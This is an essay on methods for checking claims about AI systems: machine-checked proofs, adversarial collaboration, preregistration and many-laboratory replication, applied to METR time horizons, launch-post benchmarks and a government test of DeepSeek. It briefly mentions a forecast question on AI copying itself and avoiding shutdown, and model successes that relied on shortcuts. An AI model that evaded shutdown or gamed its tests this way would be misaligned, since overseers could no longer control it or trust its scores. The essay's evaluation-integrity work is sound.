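Outsiders can verify a few claims about unreleased systems without an insider's help. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and wrote its proofs in a form that a computer can check. As Taylor points out, anyone can download those proofs and verify them in minutes. Outsiders could not run the model, just as they could not read Anthropic's records, but they did not need to run it to check the proofs.

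To write such a proof, the author states the theorem and every step in a formal language. A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The part of the checker that has to be right is small, and many people have examined it. The checker rejects an invalid step whether the author is a mathematician, an honest company or a dishonest one.

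Machine-checked proofs reverse the usual situation, in which a claim takes less effort to make than to check. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a machine-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work for a single agent. Almost nobody could rerun the search, but that isn't necessary to know that the proof is correct.

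In the same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had written it in 11 days under one researcher. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, so mathematicians already believed it. With the new proof, they no longer have to rely on the few specialists who can follow every part of the argument.

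A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as its author wrote it, but people still have to check that this formal statement matches the headline. For Fermat's Last Theorem this takes a minute, since the formal statement is about one line long and uses only whole numbers. The Navier–Stokes statement depends on definitions of a smooth flow, a solution and a breakdown, and an error in any of them could make the theorem weaker than it looks. For instance, if the definitions included conditions that no flow can meet, the theorem would be easy to prove but would apply to no flow. Reading the definitions takes expertise, but it is far less work than reading the proof.

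Even a correct statement can be narrower than the headline. OpenAI's theorem concerns a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. The Millennium Prize rules allow such a force, so the result answers the prize question. But many people who read that fluids can blow up would have imagined a fluid with no outside force. Mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of that case on 20 November, also with a computer-checkable version.

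The certificate shows that the theorem was proved, but not how much of the work the AI did. A checker accepts the same file whether a model worked alone or a mathematician supplied the decisive idea and the model filled in the details. Anthropic's agents had a published human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to follow, and they may also have been able to draw on Kevin Buzzard's public project at Imperial College London to translate the proof into Lean. To judge what the 11 days show about the agents, one would want to know how often the researcher corrected them and what material they started with.

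The proofs also don't show how many problems OpenAI's model failed to solve. Solving ten problems out of twelve would be stronger evidence of its ability than solving ten out of a thousand, but the ten files would be the same in both cases. A critic can't find the failure rate by giving the same problems to a later model, because the solutions are now public and the later model may have learned them. A better test would use new problems, fix the number of attempts in advance, and record everything people typed.

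Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about unpublished work that Buckmaster was doing with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and the company says that those prompts could not have influenced its model. Readers can accept OpenAI's proof without knowing who deserves credit for the method. Dated drafts could show what Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked out and when, but finding out whether any of it reached OpenAI's agents would require the company's internal logs and training data, which outsiders cannot see.

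## Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design one study together, after each has written down what they expect it to find. In the disputes over METR's time horizons and Google's chip layouts, by contrast, each side mostly ran its own analysis and then criticised the other's. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers did most to establish the method, and Knowledge at Wharton credits Kahneman with the idea, but a very similar approach is older. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set, published experiments they had designed together. In 2001 Mellers arbitrated between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig in a dispute about a common mistake in judging probabilities.

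### The procedure

Suppose a sceptic thinks that the invented laboratory's 60% tells us little about expert work. An adversarial collaboration between them would go roughly like this:

1. They agree on the disputed question. "Is the model any good?" is too vague, so they might ask how many of its 120 passing answers a working professional would accept without changes.
2. Each side writes down a prediction and the result that would count against it. The laboratory might predict at least 90 acceptances and the sceptic fewer than 50.
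3. They appoint an arbiter whom both trust, to settle arguments about the design and keep the data out of both sides' hands.
4. They fix the analysis before anyone sees results, including who counts as a professional and what happens when two professionals disagree.
5. They publish together, whatever the result, and either side may add its own interpretation.

This procedure weakens the experimenters' regress, because the laboratory can't easily blame a setup it approved in advance. Real collaborations often skip or loosen some of the steps.

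### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising well beyond $200,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth asked Mellers to act as facilitator, and the three published *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023).

Kahneman and Killingsworth began by agreeing that their earlier results on income and happiness were both valid and needed a common explanation. Kahneman's came from more than 450,000 survey responses, in which people answered yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before. Killingsworth had 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who rated how they felt at random moments on a continuous scale. The collaborators suspected that happiness stopped rising with income only for an unhappy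 minority, so they reanalysed Killingsworth's data separately for people at different levels of happiness.

For people at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope relating happiness to the logarithm of income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slopes were nearly equal, at 1.33 and 1.21. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Killingsworth had missed this because he averaged everyone together, and the flattening among the least happy people largely cancelled out the steepening among the happiest.

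In Kahneman and Deaton's data, people with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the questions could distinguish unhappy people from the rest but not contented people from very happy ones. AI benchmarks have the same problem once strong models all score near 100%.

Both men had published a claim that was too simple, and both put their names to the correction. The case was favourable, though, because the data already existed and the explanation they found showed that each was partly right. Killingsworth and colleagues say they "benefited from luck". They also worked out the details of the analysis over many drafts, Killingsworth analysed the data himself, and Deaton took no part.

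### Two theories of consciousness

In the largest adversarial collaboration so far, the Cogitate Consortium brought together neutral researchers and supporters of two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience to test both theories. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters place that network mainly at the back of the brain.

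*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people and magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes already implanted in 34 epilepsy patients.

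The two sides had agreed on three predictions, with criteria for passing and failing. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. In the two scanner groups, they refined their methods on a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest.

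Each theory got some things right, but each also made a prediction that failed. The researchers did not find the predicted burst at the front of the brain when the picture vanished, or the predicted lasting synchrony at the back. The consortium declined to name a winner and gave each camp space to interpret the results. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Adversarial Collaboration Drives Breakthroughs in Understanding Human Consciousness*, the funder's own account, reports that three judges thought integrated information theory had done slightly better.

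In July 2023, before the paper was in print, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, a reviewer for Nature, judged that the project had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction (Zimmer 2025, The New York Times). That September Lau and others published an open letter, with 124 signatories, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues 2025), some of the critics argued that the theory's core claims can't be tested even in principle.

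The critics have a point about the theories' cores. Ferrante and colleagues say that either theory's mathematical or computational core is hard to test directly, so they tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises. A theorist could therefore give up the claim about location and keep the rest of the theory. A related project on consciousness had a similar difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* says that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can push researchers towards predictions peripheral to the theories.

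But the negative findings are still useful. Both camps had accepted the test in advance, so workspace theorists now have to explain why the front of the brain responded strongly when the picture appeared but not when it vanished. Before the study, each camp could keep collecting evidence for its own theory without having to explain a result like that.

### Forecasts of AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, applied the method to a disagreement with no experiment to settle it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about that risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in prediction contests. For eight weeks the participants read, debated and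 revised their forecasts.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Events outside the project contributed to that fall. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate.

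Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants for cruxes, questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. However, the two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of AI doing humanity severe harm over the next thousand years.

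This project, published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), shows how little eight weeks of careful argument can change people's views when no new evidence arrives. It is weaker evidence about disputes in which the two sides can measure something.

### What usually comes of it

Nobody has compared many adversarial collaborations with similar disputes handled in the usual way. The broadest evidence is a survey of 29 scholars from 13 projects, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025). About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. None reported that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough.

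The scholars were much more positive about the work itself. Most thought it better than their other published papers, and none thought it worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. Most found it harder than ordinary research, mainly because they had to agree on the methods first, but serious conflict was rare. The neutral arbiters among them saw each team give up design choices that would have favoured its own theory.

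These results probably overstate the method's benefits. Isch and colleagues approached 87 people, but those who had abandoned a project did not reply, and everyone who did reply had finished a collaboration or nearly finished one. The scholars were also judging the quality of their own papers. The survey does support the claims that an opponent can improve the design of a test, and that whether the opponent changes their mind is a poor measure of success.

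Opponents do sometimes move closer to agreement. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about whether people overestimate the number of minority faces in a crowd, and whether they do so more when those faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models sorted the rival claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. The overestimates were larger for minorities in people's own communities, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results. Unlike the disagreement about AI risk in 2100, this one was narrow and an experiment could settle it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the language models helped.

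### Attempts in AI

The best-known attempt in AI is a joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a decade, and *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay that expects slower, more ordinary economic change. The two sides agreed that aligning AI with human aims is still an unsolved problem, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that developers should accept independent audits. The statement is a useful start because it shows where they agree and disagree. But they collected no data together, and the statement doesn't commit either side to accepting the outcome of a test.

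No evaluator seems to have published a study run jointly with its critics in 2026. When a reader suggested in Transformer that Witkin work with METR, Witkin did not commit to it. Adversarial collaboration would suit the dispute over METR's human completion times well, because the two sides disagree about something that could be measured.

### A proposal: re-timing METR's tasks

Witkin and METR both think the times METR reports for humans to complete its tasks are probably too long, but METR defends its estimate of how fast the time horizon doubles. The useful question is therefore whether the error grows with task length.

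Let *M* be the time in minutes that METR lists for a task and *E* the time that a specialist needs. A simple way to relate them is

E = c × M^(1 − b)

Here *c* is an error common to every task, and *b* measures how quickly the error grows as tasks get longer. When *M* doubles, *E* grows only by a factor of 2^(1 − b), so

corrected doubling time = METR's doubling time / (1 − b)

The common error *c* drops out, which is METR's defence in algebraic form. In Witkin's example, a specialist needs one hour for a task that METR lists at five hours. If the one-minute times are correct, then in minutes 60 = 300^(1 − *b*), so *b* is about 0.28.

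**Tasks.** METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) groups the tasks into about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks each. The study would use 40 tasks, no two from the same family, eight at each of five lengths: about four minutes, 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours.

**People.** Three specialists would attempt each task, all of whom do that kind of work for a living but have not seen the task before. METR should be able to accept this, since its researcher David Rein says in Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR wants its times to come from people who would naturally do such tasks in the real world.

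**Pay.** Each task would pay a fixed $150 for every hour METR lists for it. Somebody who finishes a four-hour task in one hour would still receive $600, so working slowly would gain them nothing. Those who fail after a genuine attempt would receive half. METR leaves failures out of its averages, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons (METR, 2026). Here the arbiter would watch the recordings and exclude only failures of that kind. Anyone else who ran out of time would count as needing at least the time allowed.

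Specialists might be faster because they are more skilled or because the pay scheme is better. To separate these explanations, three engineers with backgrounds like those of METR's original baseliners would also do the one-hour and four-hour tasks for the fixed fee, so those 16 tasks would have to be ones for which METR has measured times.

The arbiter should be someone with no public position on the chart, perhaps a labour economist who has studied how long jobs take. Nguyen and Fithian know the data well, but they have already published an analysis that takes METR's human times as given. The arbiter would draw the sample, hold the recordings and run the analysis, and METR would supply the tasks and scoring programs.

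The predictions below are guesses based on what each side has said. Neither side has made predictions in this form, and both would need to replace these with their own.

| Question | METR's likely prediction | Witkin's likely prediction | Result against METR | Result against Witkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the error grow with task length? | *b* is 0.1 or less | *b* is about 0.28 | *b* above 0.2 | *b* below 0.1 |
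| Did METR's pay scheme slow people down? | Hardly at all | Yes | Similar engineers on a fixed fee finish at least 25% sooner | They finish less than 10% sooner |
| Are the listed times too noisy to use? | At least 32 of 40 tasks fall within a factor of four of the fitted curve | Far fewer do | Fewer than 26 do | 32 or more do |

The last row covers the possibility that Witkin may refuse to name a value of *b*, arguing that the errors are unpredictable. If they are unpredictable, the specialists' times should scatter widely around any curve. The threshold of 32 out of 40 tasks matches the 80% accuracy that METR found for its expert estimates.

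If individual tasks typically differ from the curve by a factor of three, 40 tasks would give an estimate of *b* accurate to within about 0.17. That is enough to distinguish 0.28 from zero, but a result between 0.1 and 0.2 would be inconclusive, and both sides should agree beforehand to report it that way.

The specialists' fees would come to about $77,000 and the extra engineers' to $18,000. Recruiting, the arbiter, reviewing the recordings and paying the critics might add $100,000. The total would then be roughly $200,000, compared with the $150,000 or more that METR spent on its original human times. A consciousness project from the same programme as Cogitate received $3.6 million for three years, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Grant pits major theories of consciousness against each other* (2022). Re-timing is much cheaper because the tasks and scoring programs already exist.

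The result would affect more than the estimated doubling time. On the alternative measure that compares a model's reliability with people's, Claude Opus 4.5 has practically caught up with METR's current baseliners, so the formula gives it an absurd horizon of 444 billion minutes. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the figure would drop to 36 minutes if well-motivated people were about twice as fast on the longest tasks. The estimated date when AI matches people would move much less, from early to late 2026.

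### Doubts about the method

Cogitate took seven years from its first planning meeting to publication in Nature, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Part of the delay came from designing the experiment from scratch, laboratory closures during the pandemic and a long peer review. The re-timing study could probably finish in six months. Its results would stay useful after any particular model is replaced, because METR compares every new model with the same human times. METR will eventually need longer tasks, but knowing whether errors grow with task length would still help it to time them. An adversarial collaboration is too slow for a launch score that people will forget in a month, and a quick outside rerun would do more good.

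**Unequal resources.** METR has a staff and private tasks, while Witkin is one writer who has said he is busy. The budget above therefore includes pay for the critics, and the arbiter controls the data instead of METR. Cogitate went further and had neutral teams do all the testing. Money would not help if a laboratory refused to take part. For example, nobody could make Google run an agreed comparison on its own chip designs. Large customers might have more success with an AI laboratory if they asked for such a test before buying.

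A claimant could also choose a lenient opponent, lose a few minor points and announce that its critics were satisfied. The advice that Isch and colleagues collected from scholars makes this more likely, because it recommends adversaries who are open, calm and friendly. Critics should therefore choose their own representative, and the claimant should be able to veto that choice only for a stated reason. The arbiter could also publish the plan a few weeks before testing starts and invite objections from anyone. Lau's complaint about where Cogitate looked in the brain would have been more useful before the scans than after them. Outsiders who stay silent during those weeks could still criticise the result, but readers could fairly ask why they had not objected earlier.

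## Registered reports and preregistration

A claimant who can't find a willing opponent for an adversarial collaboration can still write down the test before running it. In preregistration, researchers post a time-stamped record of their hypotheses and analysis plan in a public registry before they see the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews that plan and, before any results exist, decides whether to publish the paper.

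### What each method prevents

Preregistration targets researchers who choose their analysis after seeing what each option gives. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher uses the usual threshold, under which chance alone produces a "significant" result 5% of the time. If there are 20 independent ways to analyse the trial, the chance that at least one of them shows an effect is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

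Different analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance is lower, but the researcher can still report the one success and leave out the 19 failures. Statisticians call this p-hacking. Researchers can still do it after publishing a plan, but anyone can compare the plan with the paper and see what changed.

Preregistration does much less to keep results from going unpublished, because a researcher can abandon a dull study and a journal can reject it. Registered reports, which began in 2013, remove most of that choice. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes the steps. Authors submit their question, their methods and any preliminary evidence, and reviewers can correct a bad design at this stage. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish whatever the study finds, provided the authors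 follow the plan. Once the results are in, reviewers check only whether the authors did what they proposed and interpreted the results responsibly.

### Evidence from psychology and economics

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

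A short calculation shows why 96% is too high to be believable:

share of positive results = (share of true hypotheses × power) + (share of false hypotheses × 5%)

Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. With a respectable power of 80%, even a field that tested only true hypotheses would get positive results 80% of the time. At the same power, a positive result rate of 44% would mean that about half the hypotheses were true. The comparison may still exaggerate the benefit of registered reports, since researchers may choose that format for ideas they doubt.

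Preregistration seems to do less when no journal has promised to publish the study whatever its results. When another team compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, it did not find fewer positive results among the preregistered ones, although they typically had larger samples.

Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to judge 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers that either had the same lead authors or covered similar topics in the same journals. Reviewers rated the question and the methods before they read the results. On average, registered reports did better on all 19 criteria, substantially for the rigour of the methods and analysis but only slightly for novelty. Studies were not randomly assigned to a format, so the difference may arise because more careful teams chose registered reports.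 Errington worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format.

Economists often register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, so researchers can separate the effect of registering from the effect of planning the analysis. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines 15,992 test statistics from 314 randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Of these papers, 83 had registered before the trial ended, and 44 of the 83 included a detailed analysis plan. The study compares how many results fell just above the significance threshold with how many fell just below. Without p-hacking or selective publication, the two numbers should be about equal.

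Brodeur, Cook and colleagues found that registration alone made no detectable difference to p-hacking or selective publication around the 5% threshold, but papers with a detailed plan showed less sign of both. Better researchers may write better plans, so the plans may not have caused the difference. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link might weaken if journals made plans compulsory. An AI company's claim to have preregistered an evaluation is of little use to readers unless they can read a specific plan.

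### A paper that misdescribed its own preregistration

In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in Nature Human Behaviour that psychologists who used large samples, preregistration and open methods had produced findings that replicated at a high rate. The team included the executive director of the Center for Open Science. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) reproduces the journal's reasons, which included "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the team had written in the paper that they preregistered them.

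Bak-Coleman and Devezer found, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, that the team originally planned the project to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink. The results did not support that idea, and the team's paper led with replicability and put most of those results in its supplement.

The retraction removes one piece of evidence for preregistration, but the studies by Scheel, Soderberg and Brodeur don't depend on it. It also shows how a public plan helps critics, who caught the problem by comparing the paper with the files its authors had posted. One of them, Jessica (2023), a computer scientist who writes on Gelman's blog, searched the files and found no plan for the main analysis. But the correction was slow and laborious. Two peer reviewers had complained before publication about missing details of the pilot studies, and the journal's later investigation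 took more than seven months, according to *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024). Someone has to compare the plan with the paper, and in this case nobody did so effectively before publication.

### The same faults in launch posts

AI laboratories make similar choices when they launch a model, and can do so after seeing the scores. The May 2026 proposal for outside launch tests gives several examples. Its author had previously written OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified.

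Developers change their test settings between launches. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, OpenAI had o1 answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. It used eight answers for o3, and by GPT-5 it had apparently stopped combining answers this way and had added tools. Anthropic reported SWE-bench Verified scores without reasoning for Claude 4 and with reasoning for Opus 4.6. Some of these changes probably lowered scores, so they weren't necessarily meant to flatter the model. But readers who compare two launches can't tell how much of the gain came from the model.

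Trials can also drop out. The proposal gives the example of a team that plans ten runs, loses three to technical faults just before launch, and reports the average of only five of the remaining seven. The team could choose which two valid runs to leave out. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, dropping the two worst would raise the average by a little under a point. That is a small gain, but laboratories sometimes advertise leads of about that size.

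A laboratory can also test many versions and report the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, before it released Llama 4. Companies with this access could withdraw scores they didn't like. If 27 equally good variants each received a score with a random error of 10 points, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. Choosing the best variant is a sensible way to develop a product, but to report its score honestly, the company should test it again on fresh votes.

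Finally, a company can choose which benchmarks to report. Baack and colleagues found that 38.5% of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one release. Some were probably too new to have appeared earlier, and others may have become too easy. A company could also have dropped a benchmark because its new model did badly on it. Without an earlier list of what the company planned to report, readers can't tell which reason applies.

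### The US government's test of DeepSeek

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI had chosen its own benchmarks beforehand, and on those it judged the model to be about eight months behind the best American models.

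CAISI (2026) published these scores:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
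| PortBench (software, held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles, held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on four of the first five tests but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the last three. DeepSeek had not reported results for any of those three. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes CAISI's benchmarks as a "pre-committed, held-out set", but only two of the nine were held out. The model did just as badly on the hacking test, which CAISI built from challenges on a university's platform. Training on leaked answers may therefore explain less of the gap than the choice of skills to test.

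CAISI also checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a badly configured model a less likely explanation for the result.

The commitment is less convincing than a registration would be. CAISI states that it did not pick benchmarks on the basis of results, but it cites no dated public plan. As a US agency comparing a Chinese model with American ones, it has some interest in the answer. Details such as weighting also affect the result. DeepSeek's average is about 5 points below Opus 4.6's if all nine benchmarks count equally, and about 8 points below if each of CAISI's five subject areas counts equally, as in its own calculation. Both choices are reasonable, so a dated plan would have strengthened the finding.

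### Preregistered studies of AI

The most informative example so far is a trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. There was reason to expect a large effect because, as METR notes, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

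The registered main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The same data could have supported a more alarming headline. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues reported this as a secondary result. They also combined all the tasks in an analysis they labelled post hoc, which estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people completed the main outcome, so the trial can't show that AI gave no help, and today's models are much stronger. But the registration stopped anyone from choosing the main result to alarm or reassure.

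Other AI researchers have used registration to show where they departed from their plans. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of how often models leave out important medical information, lists each planned analysis beside the one that was run. Under the registered method, five of the six models met the test's criterion for harmful omission and GPT-5.2 narrowly did not. The plan excluded GPT-5.2's empty answers, but the published analysis counted them as omissions. Either choice is defensible, and readers can see how much the choice affects the results.

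For *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, researchers wrote down 13 predictions and drafted the text they would publish if each one failed, all before they scored the final test set. They ran the test once, and nine of the 13 outcomes were exactly as predicted. Companies could easily do the same, and drafting the text early would help them because it is much harder to write honestly about a disappointing score on the eve of a launch.

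### A registration for the invented laboratory

Before running its new model on the 200 expert tasks, the invented laboratory could have posted this page:

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Our model completes at least half of expert tasks." |
| Version | Release candidate 3, with a digital fingerprint of its weights, at the highest effort setting on sale. Any change to the model before launch means a new run. |
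| Harness | The laboratory's own harness, version 2.1, with no web access and a four-hour limit. The laboratory tried five harnesses on its previous model and chose this one. |
| Tasks | All 200 tasks, written by working professionals and unseen by the staff who train the model. An outside evaluator holds a copy. A task leaves the total only if two reviewers who have not seen the results find it broken. |
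| Attempts | Three per task, and all 600 count. If a server fails, the laboratory reruns the attempt once. A second server failure counts as a failed attempt. |
| Main figure | Passes divided by attempts, with a 95% interval. |
| Threshold | The laboratory makes the claim only if the whole interval lies above 50%. |
| Other scores | Results on six named public benchmarks, whatever they are. |
| If the result disappoints | The launch post opens its results with: "The model passed X% of attempts, short of our target." Other ways of counting appear below, labelled as chosen afterwards. If the laboratory cancels the launch, it publishes the results within 90 days. |

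Counted this way, the laboratory's score is 43%. The 95% interval runs from about 37% to 49%, allowing for the tendency of attempts at the same task to succeed or fail together. The laboratory would therefore have had to publish the disappointing sentence. It could still have reported the 60%, but not as the headline.

The page would also have prevented the kind of confusion that followed o3's FrontierMath score, because it ties the claim to a version and setting that customers can buy.

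This is still only a preregistration, because the laboratory could break its promise and publish nothing. A company has no journal that agrees in advance to publish its results. The nearest equivalent to a registered report would be an outside launch test of the kind proposed in May 2026, with the evaluator also reviewing the plan beforehand. If that is too expensive, the laboratory could at least send the evaluator every result as soon as the run ends, with permission to publish after 90 days.

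### Objections

Models change every few weeks, so researchers can register a procedure before the model they will test it on exists. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers settle their prompts and settings on current models, register them, and run the real test on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two questions with known answers, using 11 configurations and 20 models. In 67 cases a configuration gave a misleading result on one model, and in 49 of those (73%) it did not mislead on the next. Some of that drop is luck failing to repeat, which a fresh test is supposed to expose. On one question, a result counted as hacked if a model gave the wrong impression on as few as 53 of 100 items instead of 50, which a fair coin would do about three times in ten.

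The median wait for the next model from the four companies in the study was 10.3 days. A laboratory that builds its own models does not have to wait. It could tune its harness on the model it already sells, register the page, and run the test once on the new model.

Exploration is legitimate, and much of what researchers know about AI came from noticing something they had not planned to look for. METR, for example, halved its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon after its reviewers spotted successes that relied on shortcuts. A plan that forbade such corrections would have left the wrong figure in place. Registration should allow them, provided the laboratory publishes the figure with and without the correction and explains the change. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) commits its researchers to never editing a registered file, even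 if they later find a flaw in it, so the original stays available for comparison.

Preregistration doesn't fix a bad test, though. If the invented laboratory's tasks don't resemble expert work, registering them in advance doesn't make the score more meaningful. Commenting on the Protzko retraction, Gelman similarly said that preregistration can improve good science but can't turn bad science into good science.

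Companies may want to keep their plans private until launch so that rivals don't learn about it, but a private plan doesn't bind them if outsiders can't verify when it was written. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) froze its plan in a private repository and published a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The paper acknowledges that nobody independent recorded the date. Readers can confirm that a copy of the plan matches the hash, but they have to trust the researchers about when they wrote it.

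The laboratory can establish the plan's date without revealing the plan by publicly posting the hash before the test. But it could still post ten hashes for ten plans with different thresholds and later reveal only the plan its model satisfied. An independent registry could prevent this by showing how many sealed plans each company has filed and opening all of them on a date fixed at filing. The plan also has to be older than the results. *Frontier Lag* reports a public registration time-stamped before the paper's release, but that alone doesn't show that the plan came before the data. For a launch, the outside evaluator who holds the tasks could release them to the laboratory only after the registry has recorded the plan.

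## Many-laboratory replication

A laboratory that registers its plan can still make mistakes in carrying it out, and readers can't tell from one score how much it depends on that laboratory's way of testing. In a many-laboratory replication, independent teams follow one protocol, and the organisers pool and compare the results. The pooled figure is more precise than any single team's, and the comparison shows whether the result depends on which team ran the test.

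### Measuring disagreement between teams

Ten teams will not get ten identical numbers, because each tests a limited number of people or tasks. The organisers therefore calculate how much the results would scatter by chance and check whether they scatter more than that. If every team repeats a test the same number of times,

τ² = S² − σ² / n

Here *S* is the standard deviation of the teams' average scores, σ is the standard deviation of repeated runs within one team, and *n* is the number of runs that each team averages. τ (tau) is the spread between teams that chance does not explain. If the right-hand side is negative, analysts set τ to zero. They use the Q statistic to test whether the teams' averages vary more than chance would plausibly explain.

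Psychologists usually express an effect as the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If an effect averages 0.6 across many teams and the true effect has a standard deviation (τ) of 0.1 between teams, about 95% of teams have a true effect between 0.4 and 0.8, so the effect exists for all of them and varies modestly in size.

### The record in psychology and cancer research

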